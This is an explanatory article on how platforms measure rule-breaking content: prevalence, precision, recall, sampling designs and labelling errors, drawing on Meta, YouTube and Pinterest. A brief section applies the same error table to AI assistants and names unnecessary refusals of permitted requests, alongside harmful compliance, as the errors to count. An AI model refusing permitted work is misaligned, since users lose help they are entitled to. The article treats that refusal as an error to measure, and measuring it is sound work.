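# Prevalence and enforcement accuracy: how platforms measure rule-breaking content, and how the same methods can measure AI assistants

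## The four outcomes of enforcing a rule, and the rates drawn from them

Prevalence and enforcement accuracy measure how well an online platform enforces its content rules. Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. Enforcement accuracy covers how often the platform is right when it removes something and how much rule-breaking content it misses. Social media companies estimate both for posts, photos and videos, and publish some of the estimates. The same methods can measure AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because their developers also have policies on what the assistants should help with and what they should refuse.

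### Written rules and enforcement reports

Enforcement begins with a written policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sets out what users may and may not post in its Community Standards. YouTube's Community Guidelines ban pornography, incitement to violence, harassment and hate speech, among other things. Platforms learn of possible violations in several ways. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists flags from automated systems, members of a Priority Flagger program and ordinary users. Software decides some cases alone, and human reviewers decide others, particularly where context matters. Rosen (2018), then Facebook's vice president of product management, wrote in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* that the company's hate speech technology still worked poorly and that review teams had to check it. When a platform finds a violation, it usually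 removes the item, but it puts a warning label on some material instead.

Platforms began publishing regular figures on how they enforce their own rules in 2018. Google launched its first transparency report in 2010 and Facebook followed in 2013, according to a timeline from Meta (2023), but Facebook's first report covered government requests for data. YouTube's *More information, faster removals, more people* (2018), a blog post of 23 April, introduced a quarterly report on how the company enforced its rules. YouTube removed over 8 million videos in the last three months of 2017, and machines were the first to flag 6.7 million of them.

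Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018, three weeks after it published the internal guidelines its reviewers use. The report covered graphic violence, adult nudity and sexual activity, terrorist propaganda, hate speech, spam and fake accounts. In these areas, it reported how much violating content people saw, how much Facebook removed, and how much its technology found before anyone reported it. For adult nudity, Rosen wrote that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of content in the first quarter of 2018, and estimated that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

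The list of metrics has grown since. Meta's *Sharing results*, a guide to the report last updated in November 2024, has five:

- prevalence, the estimated percentage of times people see violating content;
- content actioned, the number of items Meta acted on for breaking its rules;
- proactive rate, the percentage of those items that Meta found before users reported them;
- appealed content, the number of those items whose removal or restriction people contested;
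- restored content, the number of items Meta put back after acting on them.

Meta added the figures on appeals and restored content in May 2019, after a panel of outside experts had examined its metrics. According to Facebook's account of the findings, in Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the panel thought the existing metrics reasonable but recommended others, including the accuracy of enforcement. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* notes that the panel specifically asked for precision and recall. Meta first published precision in December 2025, more than six years later, along with an estimated count of wrongful removals. Neither the five metrics above nor the aggregate measures in Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* include recall.

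### Four outcomes and three rates

A post either breaks a rule or does not, and the platform either acts on it or leaves it alone. Every post therefore falls into one of four groups. Precision, recall and the false positive rate are ratios calculated from the sizes of these groups.

Suppose a small platform carries 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 1,000 of them break its rule against harassment. The platform removes 800 posts, of which 720 broke the rule and 80 did not.

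| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Removed** | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 800 |
| **Left up** | 280 (false negatives) | 998,920 (true negatives) | 999,200 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the platform treated the post as a violation. A false positive is a wrongful removal, and a false negative is a violation that the platform missed. The three rates follow from the table:

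- **Precision** is the share of removed posts that did break the rule. It equals true positives divided by all positives: 720 / 800 = 90%.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. It equals true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives: 720 / 1,000 = 72%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of permitted posts that the platform removed anyway. It equals false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives: 80 / 999,000, or about 0.008%.

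Precision measures how often removals are justified, and recall measures how thoroughly the platform enforces the rule. *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) connects these two rates to rights under European law. Removing lawful speech interferes with freedom of expression, while leaving illegal hate speech up fails to protect people from discrimination. The false positive rate is the chance that a permitted post is removed by mistake, here about 1 in 12,500.

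The same errors can look serious or trivial depending on the denominator. The 80 wrongful removals are 10% of removals but only 0.008% of permitted posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports the company's errors both ways, as about 1 in 10 removed items and as fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all items that users produced. The second figure is close to a false positive rate. Its denominator also includes violating content, but violations are so rare that this makes little difference. A later edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

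A low error rate can also affect many people. In a review it took up in October 2021, the Oversight Board, which examines Meta's content decisions, noted that Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day. Meta's *False Positive Volume* similarly explains that the newer count of wrongful removals shows how many items the errors affect, which a percentage does not.

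### Why overall accuracy and removal counts mislead

Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor measure of enforcement when violations are rare. The platform in the example has an accuracy of 99.96%, but it would have scored 99.9% by removing nothing, because 999,000 of its million posts broke no rules.

Wei and colleagues found the same problem in real comments. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which people had labelled roughly 100,000 as toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy.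 Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret the term as precision and recall, because platforms could otherwise choose whichever measure makes them look best.

Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Moderation software typically scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and acts when the score passes a threshold. If the platform in the example raised its threshold, it might remove only 500 posts, 490 of them rightly. Precision would rise to 98% and recall would fall to 49%. With a lower threshold, it might remove 1,800 posts, 900 of them rightly, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%. A better classifier can improve both rates, but for a given classifier, setting the threshold means choosing between more wrongful removals and more missed violations. A platform that publishes only one of the rates shows only part of that choice.

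The number of removals settles none of this. Here is the original month next to two others, all invented, in which the platform also carries a million posts and removes 800:

| | Month A | Month B | Month C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts removed | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Rightly removed | 720 | 400 | 792 |
| All rule-breaking posts | 1,000 | 500 | 7,920 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| Recall | 72% | 80% | 10% |
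| False positive rate | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| Violations still up | 280 | 100 | 7,128 |

In month B, half of the removals are mistakes. In month C almost none are, but the platform misses nine in ten violations. Changes in the count over time are just as ambiguous. Wei and colleagues note that a rise in hate speech removals may come from more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. A rise may also come from a fault, such as the bug that, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

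TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the professional association for people who do this work, warns that companies use the same or similar names for different metrics. For example, "false negative rate" usually means the share of violations that the platform missed, which is 28% in month A. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of posts still up that break the rules, which is 280 out of 999,200, or about 0.03%. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, so it helps to check the denominators before comparing reports.

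### Random samples and confidence intervals

A platform knows the row totals in the table exactly because its logs record what it removed, but the logs do not show whether each post broke the rule. Davy, a former data scientist in an online company's trust and safety team, distinguishes operational metrics, which count what a system did, from evaluation metrics, which need a human judgement on whether it was right. Nobody can judge every post on a large platform, so companies have people label a sample and estimate the rest from it.

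The sample has to be random, so in the simplest case every item has the same chance of selection. A sample of posts that users have reported would be biased, because people report some kinds of violation much more readily than others. To estimate precision, the platform draws a random sample of the items it acted on, and labellers judge each one again under the policy. To estimate recall, it also needs an estimate of the violations it missed, so labellers review a sample of what it left up.

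Suppose a large platform draws 400 removals at random and labellers find that 360 were right. The estimate of precision is 90%, but a different 400 might have given 88% or 91%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, in this case from about 87% to 93%. If the platform drew 100 fresh samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true figure. Larger samples give narrower ranges, but halving the width takes four times as many labels, 1,600 instead of 400.

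The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If labellers misunderstand the policy, their mistakes will recur in every sample, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate. Meta's *Precision* acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes. The company may have two people judge the same item and a third settle any disagreement.

Estimating the rate of a rare event takes far more labels than estimating that of a common one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, 2% of a platform's posts break the rules, so a sample of ten will probably contain one violation or none, which gives an estimate of 10% or 0%. The missed violations in month A are much rarer, at about 1 in every 3,600 posts still up. A random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain no violations about three times in four. Recall therefore takes many more labels to estimate than precision,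 which may be part of the reason platforms say so little about recall in public. Wei and colleagues suspect that the largest companies do calculate it internally.

### The same table for an assistant

For an AI assistant, the items are responses instead of posts. The assistant is right when it helps or refuses as its policy requires. Helping when it should refuse is harmful compliance, the counterpart of leaving a violation up. Refusing when it should help is an unnecessary refusal, the counterpart of a wrongful removal. A count of refusals is no better than a count of removals, because it mixes justified refusals with mistaken ones and leaves out every harmful response the assistant gave.

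## How prevalence is estimated from a sample of views

Prevalence counts views, unlike precision, recall and the false positive rate, which count posts. Suppose people viewed the million posts in month A 200 million times. The 280 violations that the platform missed drew 14,000 of those views, and the 720 that it removed drew 86,000 before they came down. Dividing the violating views by all views gives a prevalence of 100,000 / 200,000,000, or 0.05%, although 0.1% of the posts broke the rule. Posts that the platform eventually removed accounted for 86% of the violating views.

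A real platform has to use a labelled sample to estimate how many views go to rule-breaking content. It estimates precision and recall the same way, but for prevalence it samples views instead of posts.

### Why platforms count views instead of posts

The number of violating posts is a poor guide to how much violating material people encountered, because some posts reach millions of people and others reach nobody. The time a platform takes to remove a post is a poor guide for the same reason. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a violating video that stays up for more than a day and gets 100 views with one that gets thousands of views in the few hours before its removal. The second video led to more exposure to violating content, even though it was removed sooner.

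Facebook lists four ways violating content reaches users. The company may find it only after people have seen it, people may see it while it waits for review, a reviewer may wrongly leave it up, or it may go undetected and unreported. Prevalence covers all four, whereas a count of violations still up at the end of the month would miss content people saw before it was removed. Facebook compares the measure to air quality monitoring, where regulators sample the air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant.

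Counting views assumes that the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of times people view it, as Meta openly states. A view of a crude slur therefore counts as much as a view of a call to violence if both break the hate speech policy, and ten views by one person count as much as single views by ten people. Publishing a separate rate for each policy helps a little, because nobody has to decide how many views of nudity equal one view of terrorist propaganda, but all violating views within a policy still count equally.

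In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures prevalence. They suggest "user reach" as a companion metric, the share of daily active users who saw at least one violating item. Calculating user reach requires data on individual users, and they leave the details to future work.

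For fake accounts, Meta samples accounts instead of views. It takes a sample of the accounts that were active in the past month, labels each as fake or genuine, and reports the percentage that were fake. Meta assumes that the impact of fake accounts grows with the number that are active, even if people never come across them.

### From a view to a label

Measuring prevalence starts with defining a view. Meta records one when a post appears on a user's screen. A post with several photos counts as one view, but if the user clicks to enlarge a photo or a video player, Meta records a view of that photo or video. These choices affect both the count of rule-breaking views and the count of all views, so two platforms with the same content and users could report different rates if they define a view differently.

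The platform also decides which views to include. Meta's measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Meta does not sample every part of the services for every type of violation. It samples content in multiple languages, though fewer than it uses for enforcement, and considers the result representative of the world. Google says YouTube's prevalence measure, the Violative View Rate, leaves out spam.

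In the simplest sampling design, every view in the log has the same chance of selection. A post with a million views is then a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, and Facebook says it wants this weighting. The proportion of violating views in the sample directly estimates prevalence.

Sampling videos or posts with equal chances would measure the share of items that break the rules, rather than the share of views that go to them. YouTube's launch announcement loosely describes its method as taking a sample of videos. Google explains more precisely that YouTube samples views, then sends the videos watched in those views to reviewers.

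Labellers then judge the content against the policy. At Meta, they review the whole post, even if the sampled view showed only part of it. A view of the first photo in an album therefore counts as violating if the fifth photo broke a rule. Meta may cover violent and graphic content with a warning, and the calculation for this category includes views from before the warning was added.

### How many labels a random sample needs

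With a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by roughly

h = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the prevalence and n is the number of labelled views. Turning the formula round gives the number of labels needed for a chosen margin h:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%. To estimate a prevalence that low to within 0.01 percentage points, a platform needs 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001², or about 192,000 labels. Only about 96 of the sampled views would be violating, so labellers would spend nearly all their time reviewing permitted content.

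The precision of the estimate depends largely on how many violating views the sample contains. A margin of one fifth of the prevalence, such as 0.01 percentage points on a prevalence of 0.05%, requires about 96 violating views, however common the violation is. At a prevalence of 1%, a platform would find that many in about 9,500 random views, but at 0.01% it would have to label about 960,000.

Small changes are even harder to establish. Facebook reported the 0.05% as a decrease from 0.05–0.06% in the previous quarter. The earlier range includes 0.05%, so the published figures alone don't show whether prevalence fell or the samples differed by chance.

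### Sampling more where violations are likely

A platform can reduce the number of views it needs to label by dividing views into subsets, called strata, and sampling some strata more heavily than others. Meta does this for certain types of violation. If people viewed violations more often in Groups than in Feed, for example, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. The platform estimates the violating share within each stratum, multiplies it by that stratum's share of all views, and adds up the results. This weighting keeps the extra sampling from inflating the total.

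Suppose a platform's software flags 1% of views as risky. Of the flagged views, 4% are violating, compared with 0.01% of the other views. Overall prevalence is 1% × 4% + 99% × 0.01%, or about 0.05%. The platform can label 10,000 views and has to decide how many of them should be flagged ones. In the table, the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true prevalence, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

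| Labels spent on flagged views | Violating views found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About 1% (simple random sample) | 5 | 0.022 | ±0.044 |
| 17% | 69 | 0.012 | ±0.023 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.014 | ±0.028 |
| 90% | 360 | 0.031 | ±0.061 |

A simple random sample estimates prevalence at 0.05%, plus or minus 0.044 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be much use. Using half the labels on flagged views cuts the standard error by more than a third. About 2% of the sampled views would then be violating, forty times the true prevalence, but weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all views brings the estimate back to 0.05%.

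The best split puts only about 17% of the labels on flagged views. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics, distributes labels in proportion to each group's share of views multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For a group with violating share p, that deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). The product is 0.01 × 0.196 = 0.00196 for flagged views and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the rest, so flagged views account for about 17% of the total. With this split, the platform could reach a margin of ±0.01 points with about 54,000 labels instead of 192,000.

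A sample with more violating views can give a less precise estimate. The sample with 90% of its labels on flagged views contains 360 violating views, against 5 in the random sample, yet its standard error is larger because the few remaining labels must represent the unflagged views, which are 99% of all views. Even when the labels are split equally, one violating view among the 5,000 unflagged views raises the estimate by 0.02 percentage points, 99 times as much as one among the 5,000 flagged views.

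The calculated interval can also hide the problem. In about six out of ten samples with an equal split, the 5,000 unflagged views will contain no violations. If 4% of the flagged views are violating, as expected, the estimate will be 0.04%. The usual formula then gives a range of about 0.035% to 0.045%, which excludes the true figure, because identical labels in the unflagged group add nothing to the calculated uncertainty. A platform that uses strata therefore needs enough labels in the group where it expects few violations.

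### The figures from Meta and YouTube

Meta publishes prevalence as a range for each policy area, with quarterly figures in a report that now appears twice a year. Its report on the first half of 2026 highlights these changes:

| Policy and service | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
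| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |

On Facebook, 20 to 21 of every 10,000 views in the second quarter were of content that broke the rules on violence and gore. The ranges are 95% intervals, and those for the two quarters are far apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events and the fall in nudity to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

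A sample of views can show that prevalence changed, but not why. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook was 0.19–0.20% before it fell in late 2025, which Meta attributed to adjustments in its detection technology. By mid-2026 it was slightly above its earlier level. We would need other evidence to tell how much of each change came from enforcement and how much from events in the news.

Ranges this narrow require either many labels or an efficient sampling design. Even allowing for rounding, a range of 0.20–0.21% implies a margin of error of at most 0.01 percentage points, which would require nearly 800,000 labels in a simple random sample. According to Meta's guide, people review the samples manually. But in March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so the latest figures may depend partly on AI.

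For some violations, Meta finds too few examples to give a range, so it publishes only an upper limit. In Meta's example, a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda would mean an estimate of no more than 4 violating views in every 10,000. The true figure could be far lower. Meta warns that a limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence. Labelling more views can alone cause a limit to fall.

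YouTube reports one rate for its policies combined, the Violative View Rate. When it first published the rate in 2021, it reported 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views per 10,000. That was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017, which implies an earlier rate above 0.5%. YouTube credited much of the fall to its investment in machine learning. It had tracked the rate internally since 2017 and called it the primary measure of its work on harmful content.

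The Violative View Rate can rise when YouTube tightens its rules, because videos that it used to permit become violations before its systems have learned to find them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling content caused a slight increase in the rate in early 2025.

YouTube's rate is not comparable with any of Meta's, because it covers every policy except spam, while each of Meta's covers a single policy. YouTube also counts views of videos that people chose to watch, while Meta counts posts that appear on screen as people scroll.

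### Weighting the sample by a risk score

Pinterest extends the idea behind stratified sampling by giving each item its own chance of selection, rather than dividing views into a few groups. That chance depends on the item's views and on a score from the software that looks for violations. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest set out the mathematics.

For one day and one policy, let C be the number of views an item received. Let Y be 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Prevalence is

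θ = Σ (C × Y) / Σ C

with both sums running over every item that anyone viewed that day. This is the same ratio of violating views to all views as before. Pinterest knows C for every item from its logs, but it learns Y only for the items it labels.

Each item also has a risk score s, and its sampling weight is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the weight depends on views and on the score. If both are zero, every item is equally likely to be selected. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance of selection is proportional to views. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to enter the sample. No later correction could account for content that had no chance of selection, so the small constant ε gives every item some chance, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median.

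An item's probability on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. After labelling m draws, Pinterest can estimate prevalence with

θ̂ = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where the sums now run over the sample only. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, based on a method that the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943. Dividing by p undoes the uneven sampling: an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn as another with the same views counts for a tenth as much.

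With Pinterest's settings, p is nearly proportional to C × s, so C / p is nearly proportional to 1 / s. Views affect which items enter the sample, but a sampled item's weight depends almost entirely on its score.

Take an invented sample of 1,000 draws, of which 200 have a score of 0.8 and 800 have a score of 0.02. Labellers find 40 violations among the high-scoring draws and one among the low-scoring draws. The high-scoring draws each carry a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and the low-scoring draws carry 1 / 0.02 = 50. The estimate is

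(40 × 1.25 + 1 × 50) / (200 × 1.25 + 800 × 50) = 100 / 40,250 ≈ 0.25%

In the raw sample, 4.1% was violating, about sixteen times the estimate. Half of the estimate comes from the single low-scoring violation, so if that draw had picked a non-violating item instead, the estimate would have been about 0.12%.

The confidence interval takes account of this. For each draw, Dobi and colleagues calculate a residual, e = (C × Y − θ̂ × C) / p, which measures how much the draw pulls the estimate up or down. The standard error is

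√(Σ (e − ē)² / (m × (m − 1))) / X̂

where ē is the average residual and X̂ is the average of C / p. In the example it comes to about 0.126 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.5%. Pinterest also recalculates the estimate many times from random resamples of the day's draws, and flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the result.

A further diagnostic is the effective sample size, which shows how much information the sample loses because its weights are uneven. Writing a for C / p, the formula is

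ESS = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

The effective sample size (ESS) is m when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one draw carries nearly all the weight. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues approximate the interval's margin as 1.96 × √(θ / ESS). In the invented sample, the ESS is about 810 out of 1,000, which looks adequate even though one label accounts for half the estimate. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in the sample.

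### What Pinterest gained, and where weighting backfires

Dobi and colleagues compared this design with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs. For the same number of labels, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high with this design in three policy areas. They do not name the areas or publish their prevalence, which Pinterest treats as confidential.

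Those multiples refer to the number of violations found, not the width of the interval. To measure the effect on precision, the researchers simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% violated a policy, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 for each setting. Moving from no use of the score (γ = 0) to Pinterest's setting (γ = 1) raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval about 46% narrower. Without the score, an interval that narrow would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels.

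The quick approximation would have given the opposite result. At γ = 1 the effective sample size was 43% of the number of draws, which by that formula should have made the interval about 50% wider. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to which items break the rules, but a useful score gives violating items a high chance of being sampled and therefore small weights, so each one adds less noise. The approximation can help detect extreme weights, but it is a poor way to judge whether a score is helping.

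Raising γ further, so that sampling depended more on the score, brought a smaller gain and then a loss. At γ = 2, the interval narrowed by about another 15%, while the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as with no score. Low-scoring violations were so unlikely to be sampled that the few that were had enormous weights. The 90% row in the stratified example has the same flaw. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

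A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When the researchers made the simulated score worse at separating violating items from permitted ones, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence. This matters because platforms regularly update the software that produces the scores. If an update shifted the estimate, a change in detection could look like a change in what users saw. Pinterest checks for this by calculating prevalence with both the old and the new scores whenever it updates them.

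Platforms can also use one sample for many comparisons. Pinterest stores how each sampled item's views divide by country, by age of content, and between the home feed and search. To estimate prevalence in one country, it replaces C with the views from that country and keeps the original draw probabilities. The estimate for a small country is based on fewer violations, so its interval is usually wider.

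Pinterest runs the whole process daily, typically with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels for each policy area. It can afford this because a large language model does most of the labelling for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The sampling formulas do not account for the model's labelling mistakes. By comparing one seven-day average with the next, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% of an area's prevalence, such as a shift from 0.050% to about 0.053%. In many areas, according to Dobi and colleagues, daily changes depend less on sampling error than on how the labeller interprets ambiguous content and which topics people are viewing.

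## What can make a prevalence figure misleading

In November 2020, Facebook estimated that 0.05–0.06% of views in the third quarter went to violent and graphic content. Three months later it revised the estimate to about 0.07%, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). The new figure lies outside the original range, which covers only sampling error. Labelling mistakes, new review procedures and rule changes can all shift a prevalence figure by more than its published margin. Even an exact figure can mislead people who think it measures how many users come to harm.

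### How labelling mistakes distort the estimate

Labellers miss some violations and label some permitted content as violating. Let r be the labeller's recall, the share of violating views it labels as violating. Let f be its false positive rate, the share of permitted views it labels as violating. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence M is

M = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

The first term is the violating views that the labeller catches, and the second is the permitted views that it gets wrong.

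Dobi and colleagues give an example in which true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violating, and the labeller catches 900 of them. It also mislabels 999 of the 999,000 permitted views. It therefore counts 1,899 violations, which gives a measured prevalence of 0.19%, almost double the true figure, even though it labels about 99.9% of views correctly.

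The false positive rate matters so much here because permitted views outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1. As a proportion of the true prevalence, the error in the estimate is

f / θ − (1 − r + f)

The first part, the error from false positives, grows without limit as violations become rarer. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100%, and at 90% recall they lower it by only 10%. The table shows measured prevalence at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with good and poor recall.

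| True prevalence | Measured, 90% recall | Error | Measured, 50% recall | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.09% | −9% | 5.09% | −49% |
| 1% | 1.00% | about 0 | 0.60% | −40% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% | 0.15% | +50% |
| 0.05% | 0.145% | +190% | 0.125% | +150% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | +990% | 0.105% | +950% |

Poor recall causes most of the error in the measured figure when true prevalence is 10%. It hardly matters at 0.01%, where nearly everything the labeller counts as a violation is permitted content. Pinterest therefore tunes the instructions for its model labeller to keep false positives low, as long as recall stays acceptable.

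False positives also make real changes look smaller. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, if true prevalence halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, measured prevalence falls only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%. A change in the false positive rate can also create a false trend. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.15% while users see the same content, measured prevalence rises from 0.19% to 0.24%.

Labelling mistakes tend to push up the estimate for rare violations, and in a weighted sample, a mistake on one low-scoring item can double it. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has checked the labels. It relabels the same sampled items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy specialists.

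Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives specialists find usually come close to violating the policy and are rarely harmless, so an inflated figure may still reflect unpleasant content that users saw. But Pinterest counts these cases as errors because the figure is supposed to measure violations of the written policy.

### Correcting for known error rates

A platform that knows r and f can work back from the measured figure to the true one. Multiplying out the formula for M gives

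M = f + (r − f) × θ

and rearranging it gives

θ = (M − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, M is 0.1899%, so the corrected prevalence is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, which is the true figure.

In practice the platform has to estimate r and f by checking a sample of labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected figure. If the estimates are independent of one another, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

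(Var(M) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)) / (r − f)²

where Var is the square of the standard error. For a rare violation, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about f matters far more than uncertainty about r.

Suppose the platform checks the labels on 10,000 randomly chosen permitted views and finds ten mistakes. Its estimate of f is 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, this uncertainty alone gives the corrected prevalence a margin of about ±0.07 points. Narrowing the margin to ±0.01 points would take about 475,000 checks. Estimating recall from checks on 100 violating views would add only about ±0.007 points.

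The correction can therefore require as much human labelling as the model was meant to save. Pinterest normally gives its own teams the uncorrected figure and monitors r and f separately. It applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. In the example above, f is more than half of measured prevalence, so Pinterest would correct the figure. A small, steady f inflates measured prevalence but has little effect on comparisons over time, while an unnoticed change in f can distort them.

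The checks also have to use the same sampling design as the prevalence estimate. Suppose a tenth of permitted posts receive 90% of views, and the labeller wrongly labels 0.2% of these popular posts as violating, because they are harder to judge, but only 0.05% of the others. If the platform checks a random sample of posts, it will estimate f at 0.065%, but the rate weighted by views is 0.185%. With a true prevalence of 0.1% and recall of 90%, the measured prevalence would be 0.27%, and correcting it with the post-based rate would reduce it only to 0.23%.

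Pinterest selects items for human checking with the same probabilities as the main sample and weights the results in the same way, so the error rates describe the labeller's performance on what people viewed.

### How Pinterest validates its model labeller

Before Pinterest uses a model to measure a policy area, it tests the model and its instructions on a gold set, which contains items that policy specialists have already labelled. It also compares the model's prevalence figure with one based on the majority verdicts of three human reviewers. Pinterest uses the metric only if the differences fall within limits set for that policy. Afterwards, human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically tests the model on updated gold sets to detect changes in the model, the content or the policy.

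In relative terms, the model's accuracy on gold sets was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of theirs. Pinterest keeps the underlying accuracy confidential, so readers can tell that the model performs about as well as its reviewers, but not how well either performs.

Dobi and colleagues also compared several labellers with a single review by a trained professional who was not a policy specialist. They treated policy specialists' labels as the correct answers. The table gives the differences for one policy area, in percentage points.

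| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three human reviews, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, with the complete policy document | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Three model labels, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 |

Changing the labelling model or its instructions could shift measured prevalence substantially. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise recall by 18 points and the false positive rate by 6 points, and two configurations of GPT-5.4 differ by 10 points in recall. This is why Pinterest tests every model update and keeps to a fixed version where it can. Human labelling has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Recall was 3.3 points higher when a majority of three reviewers decided than when one reviewer did.

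The table also shows why a platform cannot simply take f from a gold set. Two of the models and the panel had false positive rates 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's. No rate can be negative, so the reviewer's must have been at least 2.7%. If labellers wrongly flagged ordinary views at that rate, they would measure a prevalence of at least 2.7% even on a platform with no violations. The gold set probably contains far more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does.

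A labeller can also miss the same violations as the software that removes content. Suppose one model does both jobs, and the platform removes everything the model recognises as a violation. The remaining violations are the ones the model cannot recognise, so it will miss them again when it measures prevalence. The measured figure could approach zero while people still see violations. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labeller separate from the models it uses for enforcement.

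The issue may become relevant to Meta, which now uses AI both to enforce its rules and to measure prevalence. Meta credited large language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook but did not say whether it also used those models as labellers. If it did, comparing their labels with those of independent human reviewers would show how much of the fall was real.

### When labelling procedures change

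Meta has repeatedly attributed rises in prevalence to changes in its own labelling. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), it reported an increase in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook after it trained labellers to identify violations more accurately, and said the increase did not mean there was more violating content on the platform.

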